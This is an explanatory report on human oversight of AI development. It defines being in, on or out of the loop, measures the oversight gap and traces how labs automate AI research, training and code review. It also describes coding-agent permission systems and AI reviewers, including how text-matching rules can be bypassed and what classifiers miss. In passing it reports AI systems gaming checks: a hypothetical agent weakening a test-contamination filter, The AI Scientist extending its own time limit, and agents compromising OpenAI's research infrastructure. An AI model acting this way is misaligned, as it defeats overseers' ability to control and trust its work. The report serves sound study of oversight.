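# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI development: what it means, where it is required, and how removing it changes risk

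## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human is in the loop when an automated process stops at a set point and cannot continue until a person has approved, changed or rejected the next step. People also use the phrase much more loosely, for almost any human involvement in a machine's decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on advanced AI and was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It uses the narrow sense, in which people keep the authority to decide by reviewing and approving actions before the system executes them.

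The loop is a cycle in which a system takes in information, proposes an action, carries it out, and takes in the result, which shapes its next proposal. One example involves a training pipeline, the chain of programs that turns raw text into a trained AI model. One program in the pipeline removes any document containing questions from the tests that the developer will later use to grade the model, because a model that has already seen the questions gets inflated scores. Suppose an AI agent has the job of making the pipeline faster. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its own between instructions.) The agent reads the logs, finds that this filter is slow, and writes a code change so that the filter checks only the first page of each document. The change is merged into the code everyone runs. The next training run starts, and the agent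 receives its speed and test scores as the results of its work.

This is a bad change because the filter now lets through test questions on page two. But the pipeline is faster and the scores have gone up, so the loop's feedback makes the change look like an improvement unless someone who knows what the filter is for reads it.

### Where a person can stand

An engineer is in the loop if a code change cannot merge until she approves it, however long she takes. A fixed point where work stops until a person consents is called an approval gate. Developers can put approval gates on merging code or starting a training run. They can also write them into a safety framework, the published policy in which a developer states which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards.

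If the change merges automatically and the engineer gets a notice with a button to reverse it, she is on the loop. The process runs while she watches, and she can interrupt it or undo what it did. If the change merges and nobody is notified, the human is out of the loop, because nobody can intervene before the effects occur.

The quickest way to tell a person in the loop from a person on the loop is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base their taxonomy on this question in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person in the loop is a "gate", and the process yields no output without her contribution. A person on the loop is a "switch", able to redirect a process that runs without her. They point to the scale of automation in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited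 time to veto before it acts. The scale treats this as one more increment, and the two levels look nearly the same on a process diagram. But if the engineer is asleep, the computer does not act at level five, while at level six it acts once the veto period ends.

Being on the loop can mean several kinds of oversight, which differ mainly in timing. Baum and Laux distinguish real-time monitoring from later review by whether the person can step in before a given output takes effect, however many hours that allows. An engineer who reverses the filter change before the next training run begins keeps the leaked questions out of that run. If she finds the change in a weekly review after the run, she can restore the filter for the next one, but the model has already learned from the questions.

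They also use "on the loop" for a mode in which a person sets limits beforehand (for example, that agents may merge changes to documentation but never to data filters) and revises them based on what happens. That use of the term seems too broad. A rule can be an excellent safeguard, but no human looks at a change that merges under it, so the human is out of the loop by the simpler test of whether anyone could have stepped in.

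One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. Similarly, the engineer might approve every merge, loosely monitor the training run, and have no part in choosing the data. So saying that there is a human in the loop is incomplete without saying which step is meant.

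Specialists use "human in the loop" in different ways. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows (2026)* applies it to systems where AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, which is close to what Baum and Laux would call "on the loop". It uses "AI in the loop" for systems where people decide and software advises. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop as confidence grows. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, looked forward to being able to "incrementally release the human".

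### Where the phrase comes from

In control engineering, the loop was a literal circuit. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with the desired value, an actuator adjusts the system, and the sensor measures again. *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (Smith, 1967), a NASA contractor report whose volume title is "Man in the Loop", treated the pilot as an element of that circuit. Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot. Engineers modelled the pilot as an equation with a gain, a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and a lag for the muscles. They also put trained test subjects in simulated cockpits to see how the whole system behaved. The phrase's meaning in simulation comes from this kind of work. A human-in-the-loop simulation is one with a live person at the controls, regardless of what that person can authorise.

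By the 1960s autopilots kept aircraft stable, and Smith described the pilot's role as having changed from stabilising element to systems manager. He argued that a pilot in command needs enough information to exercise judgement and a way to interrupt the automatic controls, but can take over competently only if he has been actively monitoring them all along. Smith reasoned that a pilot who does this is already performing like an essential part of the loop, so the designers may as well make him one.

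Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wrote that human operators remained in the large computer-centred systems of the time mainly to handle functions that it had "proved infeasible to automate". He hoped for a closer partnership in which people would set goals, judge the machine's contributions and deal with very improbable situations when they arose. That division of labour still sounds familiar, though Licklider expected it to be temporary.

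In weapons policy, the phrase came to concern whether a person authorizes an action, rather than how well an operator steadies the aircraft. Bonnie Docherty, in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, sorted weapons by whether a human must initiate the action, may abort it, or has no part in it. Baum and Laux note that the distinction between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop has an especially long history in this debate because the lawfulness of using force can depend on it.

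Machine learning uses the term in yet another sense, for people whose input trains a system. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives the simplest case as workers labelling data so that a program can learn from it, and points out that anyone who marks an email as spam is one of many humans in the loop of a learning system. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of refining chatbots, is another example, in which people rate a model's answers and training uses the ratings as a reward signal. None of these people approves what the system does next, so someone who marks an email as spam has no say over the next message the filter hides.

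Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that these meanings have become so confused that the metaphor now does harm. They point out that learning loops were never a form of oversight. Someone kept "in the loop" by a colleague receives information and is normally not expected to act on it, whereas a control loop exists to produce action. Most deployed decision systems have no loop at all, because the outcome of a loan or triage decision is not routinely fed back to the source of the information. They call the result "humanwashing", after greenwashing, because the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety without anyone showing what the human changes.

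The complaint about vagueness is fair. The claim that there is no loop is weaker for AI development, where results, such as the test scores in the example, come back and influence what happens next.

The older meanings of "human in the loop" now apply at once to someone using an AI agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user must prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with weapons, while their interactions may also be used for further training, as in machine learning. An engineer who approves the filter change could be doing all three with one click.

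### Presence, authority, understanding, answerability

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because it describes a person's position in a process, but people take it to describe what that person is able to do. It combines at least four things, some of which can be present without the others.

Presence is the easiest to arrange and prove, because the engineer only has to receive the request and have her name on it. Authority means she can actually stop the change. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call this causal power and exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The engineer has a pseudo-option if her manager routinely overturns her rejections before a deadline.

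Understanding means that she knows what the change does, what could go wrong and what she could do about it. Sterz and colleagues don't ask for perfect knowledge, only enough to reduce risk, which they take to be the purpose of oversight. In the filter example, she needs to know why the filter reads to the end of the document. Without that, she can follow every line of the new code and still miss the problem.

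Answerability means being held responsible after the fact. Rahwan gives two reasons for having a human in an AI system: to spot and correct misbehaviour, and to provide someone who bears the consequences of a mistake and so has an incentive to prevent it. A person can serve the second purpose even when she can't serve the first, because a company can record who approved each change and hold her to account even if she had ninety seconds per change and no power to refuse.

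Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer effective when she has causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions, and they argue that the first three are together enough to make her morally responsible. Organisations probably overlook self-control most easily. It includes being able to keep paying attention, and a job can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders however good her intentions. If they are right, naming an approver who lacks the time or the power gives the company someone to blame without giving it a responsible overseer.

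Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion by considering a person's causal role. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop by definition but oversees nothing. They also reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop, since a person whose approval the process needs is part of it and lacks the distance to supervise it. That is stricter than most usage. Sterz and colleagues define oversight as any supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence what it does, which would include an engineer who reads carefully at an approval gate.

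Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The miss rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer lets through. Measuring it shows whether the review catches any faults, since a reviewer who approves everything has a miss rate of 100 per cent.

### The oversight gap

Keeping a human in the loop is harder for a whole research programme than for the single code change discussed so far. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation can range from asking a chatbot for hypotheses to deploying teams of AI systems that carry out every stage.

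They define oversight of this process as the extent to which an actor understands it and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. A researcher who understands everything but never intervenes lacks full oversight, as does a manager who stops projects at random.

From there they set up four quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, which takes in expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much actually happens. The oversight gap is then

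oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula does not include a team's capacity for oversight. For example, a week's changes to a training pipeline might need ten hours of careful reading. If the team's two engineers could easily find ten hours between them but spend only four because a release is due, the gap is still six hours. Chan and colleagues stress this point, and name cost and negligence among the reasons an organisation might forgo oversight it could have had.

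Hours are a crude measure of oversight, and nobody has a good one. How much oversight a process needs depends on how much risk and delay someone will accept, and people differ about that. Chan and colleagues avoid this disagreement by looking at changes in the demand for oversight instead of its absolute level, and they propose metrics for tracking the quantities involved.

Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and AI systems that make fewer errors than people would need less checking. A developer can also use an automated reviewer, an AI system that checks the work of people or of other AI systems. But agents produce more code and experiments per week for someone to read, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them notice a mistake. An automated reviewer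 adds capacity, but it is unclear how far it can close the gap by itself, because the definition requires an actor who understands the process, and a team that sees only the reviewer's approval may understand very little of it.

Recursive self-improvement is the case in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, which then do the same. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems generate software improvements that lead to more capable AI systems, with many copies working in parallel around the clock. Shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work could slow it down. For the person approving changes, the important difference is that each turn of the loop produces the system that proposes changes in the next. The model that trained on leaked test questions scores higher than it should. If the developer uses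 that score to choose its next coding agent, the faulty filter has affected which system writes the next round of changes.

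## Where do people still decide when an AI model is built?

People still choose most of the problems and decide what counts as success and whether to release the finished model. AI systems now do most of the work in between, at least at the companies that publish figures about it.

Filtering data is one small part of building an AI model. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running them, analysing the results, and communicating. A developer repeats this cycle many times before releasing a model, and people's role varies considerably between stages.

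### Choosing the problem

Research teams have more ideas than computing power to test them, so someone has to decide which questions matter, which experiments get computing time and when to give up on an approach. Researchers call this skill "taste", and they have handed these decisions over to AI less than any other part of the process.

The companies' own data partly support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. Agents did more in every category in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. That measure probably understates their influence on plans, since a recommendation to drop an experiment takes one sentence, while the code to run it may take thousands of lines.

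Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. They gave Claude, the company's model, work that was dull, self-contained or easy to check. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. But several said the boundary kept shifting, and design and planning had grown from 1 to 10 per cent of the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in six months. The models have improved a lot since the survey.

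Users outside the company divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

This division can still be risky, because how a task is done can matter as much as what the task is. In the filter example, a person asked for a faster pipeline, and the agent's choice of how to speed it up caused the damage.

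### A test of research judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an attempt to measure whether models are acquiring taste. The company took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher began what turned out to be a detour. Various models then saw the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

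Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64 per cent in April 2026.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the result does not show that the model now has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that this selection rules out a like-for-like comparison. When it also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

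The two results can be combined in a rough calculation. If detours make up a share *p* of all decisions, and 20 per cent is about right for the best model too, then the model beats the person in

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

of cases. That passes one half only when *p* is above 0.68, so the researchers would have to be taking a detour in more than two-thirds of their decisions before the model came out ahead.

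Another difficulty is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but could only guess how the alternative would have. The improvement between models is better evidence than either percentage, because every model was tested on the same moments. Still, with 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

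### Writing the code

Anthropic's records attribute to Claude more than 80 per cent of the lines of code the company merged to production in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the preview of Claude Code was released in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure may be slightly low, because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people.

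Google has said that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the share was more than a quarter and that engineers then reviewed and accepted that code. Google and Anthropic may not count the same things, so the gap between Google's 75 per cent and Anthropic's 80 per cent means very little.

More importantly, neither figure measures how many decisions people have given up. A line counts as Claude's whether an engineer worked out the whole design and dictated it or typed one vague request and never read the result.

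Engineers' work has changed, though. According to Anthropic, engineers supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two or three days for a person.

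In May 2026, Claude finished 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks without needing correction, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These engineers are on the loop while the agent works, and many of its successes depend on someone noticing that it has gone off course.

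Merging code changes is the step that people still approve. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge, and human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows.

### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. People set the goal and the checks beforehand, and the model then rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, as Anthropic points out, so they don't translate into faster training of real models. The comparison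 with the researcher is still fair because both started with the same code.

Some systems cover more of the cycle. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released The AI Scientist in August 2024. It proposed ideas, edited code, ran experiments, wrote papers about them and scored the papers with an automated reviewer, for roughly $15 a paper. People supplied the topic and working code to start from. In some runs, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster.

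A second version no longer needed the starting code. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. People had chosen which three papers to send, so humans still judged which results were worth anything before the reviewers saw them.

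### The April 2026 agent study

In April 2026 Anthropic published a stronger demonstration, in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than they are. In experiments, the weaker model can stand in for the people.

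The study had a convenient way of keeping score. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method for supervising the strong model gets a score between them:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the floor is 60 per cent accuracy and the ceiling is 80 per cent. Recovering 23 per cent of the gap would mean 64.6 per cent accuracy, and recovering 97 per cent would mean 79.4 per cent.

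In the study, two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in around a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment themselves, tested their ideas and shared findings with one another.

The agents had about ten times as much working time as the two people, who would have worked roughly 80 hours between them in a week. This matters little in practice, because a company can run agents in parallel but can't easily hire ten times as many researchers for a week. A more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are the ones people need to supervise.

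Anthropic concludes that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction. This understates the importance of the scoring, which people also created. The agents received a numerical score after each attempt, so they could tell whether they were getting closer and make progress by trying many things. Most research questions have no such score. Scoring also encourages methods that suit the particular test, which may be part of why the result didn't carry over well to other settings, though that is a guess.

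### Human feedback in training

Training involves people differently. A model that has only been trained to predict text can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The standard remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps.

First, people compare answers. A person sees a question with two answers and picks the better one, usually following the developer's guidelines.

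Next, the developer fits a reward model, a program that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a number, *r*. The numbers have to predict people's choices according to this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*_A − *r*_B), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

The sigmoid turns the difference between the rewards for answers A and B into the predicted probability that a person prefers A. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Fitting adjusts the reward model to give the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made. Because only differences matter, a reward of 5 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's reward.

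Finally, the model being trained writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared, and enough training to raise the score will produce answers that score well without being good.

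The method is attractive because it can achieve a lot with little human judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same approach on language models with a team of about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

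Nobody looks at most of the answers that shape the model. Contractors judge a sample, and a reward model trained on their judgments scores the rest.

### What replaced the human raters

Developers have since found ways to avoid much of this labour, including one that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People wrote a short list of principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers in light of them, then trained on the improved versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The developers then trained a reward model on these choices, using the same formula as for human choices. In that work, AI feedback replaced human comparisons only for harmlessness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

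Tasks with answers that software can check need no comparisons. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, or a programming task comes with tests, a program can reward the model only for correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train its R1 models, which it released in January 2025. One version, R1-Zero, was trained with rewards from fixed rules and improved from about 16 to 71 per cent on a hard mathematics competition. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for this training because the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws.

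People now make fewer decisions in this part of training, but each one has a wider effect. They write the principles, choose the tasks and define what earns a reward. A contractor who picks the wrong answer once has almost no influence among thousands of comparisons, but a faulty test in a programming task rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it. Agents can also write these tests, in which case a developer who wants people to control the scoring needs someone to read them.

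### Evaluating the model

Before a developer decides what to do with a model, someone has to test what it can do and how it behaves. People choose what to test for and how much to trust the results, while AI systems run many of the tests and increasingly grade them.

AI graders helped produce the figures above. A Claude judge decided which of Anthropic's coding sessions had succeeded, and another picked the winners in the test of research judgement. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to work out how often its agents succeeded. There was good reason to use AI, since no team could read that many sessions, but any type of error that both the grader and the agent overlook will count as success. It makes sense for a person to check a sample of the grader's verdicts, particularly the ones that look too good.

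The evaluator also needs to know what happened earlier in development, because a score inflated by leaked test questions looks like any other good score.

### Deciding to scale, pause or release

OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company made several such decisions in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated computing environments for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have cyberattack capabilities that its safety framework defines as critical, and the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments.

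These decisions had real drawbacks, but they affected the total amount of research less than it might seem. A person who can stop work on one model does not necessarily control the pace of the whole programme. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, and researchers moved much of their work to other models. The allocation for those models rose by only 17.2 per cent, but it was much larger to begin with, so the increase made up about 85 per cent of the loss.

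### What it means for AI to "lead"

Anthropic has also tried to measure the process as a whole. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic says that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

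"Leads" has a specific meaning here. It is the second-highest rating on the scale that Epoch AI devised for its list of tasks:

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1: marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing | Works much as before |
| 2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
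| 3: collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs |
| 5: autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

A researcher supervising work at level 4 is therefore on the loop while the work is under way, because she has to follow it closely enough to notice when it goes wrong. She is in the loop at the end, because the output should not count as finished until she approves it. Her approval is the main difference between level 4 and level 5.

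The 26 per cent is harder to interpret than it looks. Level 4 requires a person's approval but sets no standard for it, so an analysis that someone accepts unread can still count. The other 74 per cent is not necessarily human work, since AI can do large parts of a task at level 3. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a day. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every employee hour by August. An hour of an agent's time can produce a week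 of human work or nothing useful, so these ratios are a better measure of how much there is to supervise than of how much AI has achieved.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still has to define the task. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

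Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public knowledge of the subject as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosure. Outside access has improved since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and also interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators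 had found most informative.

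## How is human approval built into AI systems in use?

A coding agent's permission system is ordinary software that sits between the AI model and the computer. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the software allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Telling the model to be careful affects what it tries to do but not what the software allows, so Anthropic directs Claude Code users to the permission settings for firm limits.

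### Which actions need approval

Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent read project files and run a fixed set of harmless commands, such as those that list or search files. According to Anthropic, the agent asks for approval before most actions that change a file, run any other command or use the network.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network connections a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can normally read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or go online. Codex also asks before using any connected tool labeled "destructive", but this only works if the tool's maker applied the label.

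In Manual mode, the engineer would see the change to the data filter before the agent made it. Codex, in its normal setup, would make the change without asking because the file is inside the project.

The approval request is short. In one example from Anthropic's documentation, the user sees the description "Run the test suite" and the command, and has to work out the consequences herself. The four possible answers are yes; yes, and don't ask again about this kind of command; yes, and switch to automatic approval; and no.

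### What a yes covers

A plain yes covers one action. If the user chooses not to be asked again about running tests, that choice applies to every later session in the same code repository, whereas permission to edit files ends with the session. If she rejects an action and adds a comment, the agent treats the comment as her reason and tries something else, but without a comment it usually stops.

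Users can also write their own rules. Anthropic's Claude Code first checks the rules that forbid an action, then those that require the user's approval, then those that allow it. It applies the first rule that matches, so a broad ban can't have exceptions.

The rules match the text of a command, which can be a poor guide to its effects. A ban on commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not block the same command with an option inserted between the two words. Allowing every command that begins with "devbox run", which launches other programs, also allows one that deletes the whole folder.

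A single approval can also cover a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes, but normally can't edit anything until the user agrees. The user can then let it carry out the whole plan with automatic approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to reflect what it would do. But a plan to speed up the data filter might leave out the fact that the faster version would read only the first page.

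### When another model gives the approval

In August 2026, Claude Code began replacing most of these prompts with a second AI model, called a classifier (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). This setup, called auto mode, has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

Auto mode still applies the user's own rules first, except for very broad permissions, which it sets aside. The agent can then read files and edit those in the project folder without review. The classifier checks nearly everything else and blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or seem to come from hostile instructions the agent has read. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the contents of files and web pages, so text hidden there can't influence it directly.

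OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, but requests go to the user unless someone turns it on. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that sessions with this reviewer stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic test cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It only checks requests to leave the sandbox, so a model that was hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer detecting it.

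With either reviewer, the user is on the loop for most of the work, but the agent may still have to wait for her. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Claude Code also treats some deletions separately. A command to delete the user's home folder, for example, brings up a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software refuses the command and the agent continues with other work. Pressing any key stops the countdown and gives the user as long as she likes to decide. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses such commands immediately.

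Both companies treat a failed review as a refusal. If the automatic reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the action doesn't run.

None of this would stop the change to the data filter. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without a classifier check, and Codex wouldn't send the edit to its reviewer either. Permission systems mainly protect computers, data and accounts, and leave the quality of the engineering to code review.

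Auto mode partly protects code review. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from approving its own proposed changes and from merging any change that no human has approved. But it lets the agent push code directly to the main branch of the repository it is working in, so a team that wants human approval for every change has to configure the repository to reject unreviewed ones.

### How people supervise coding agents

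Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of its plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone is not enough to establish this, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests it reviews, even though boredom is not a factor.

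Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers provides better evidence. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

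The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Using both the testers and the classifier would therefore have lowered the miss rate from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent, a small improvement for so many interruptions.

The experiment probably understates people's performance, since the testers had less to lose than an engineer working on her own files. The 89 per cent figure also doesn't show how often the classifier blocks actions it should allow, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Still, the difference is so large that neither problem is likely to explain all of it.

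Many users had already bypassed some or all of the approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without approval, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything. One settings file permanently allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals. For these users, an automatic reviewer replaces very little human review.

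Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how supervision changes with experience, using interactive sessions by people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Manual approval was still the default when the study was published. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent.

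Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. The study divided sessions into turns, each lasting from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

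Claude also stopped to ask questions, more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

These questions are useful, but they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. An agent that treats the first page of a document as enough has no reason to ask about the filter. Such questions may also have become rarer since the study, because auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification.

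### Browser agents

A browser agent uses websites on someone's behalf, filling in forms and clicking buttons. Its mistakes can be harder to undo than a coding agent's, because a purchase or message immediately involves somebody else. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025, it promised that ChatGPT "requests permission before taking actions of consequence" (quoted in Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*). The user can also interrupt the agent or take over the browser at any point.

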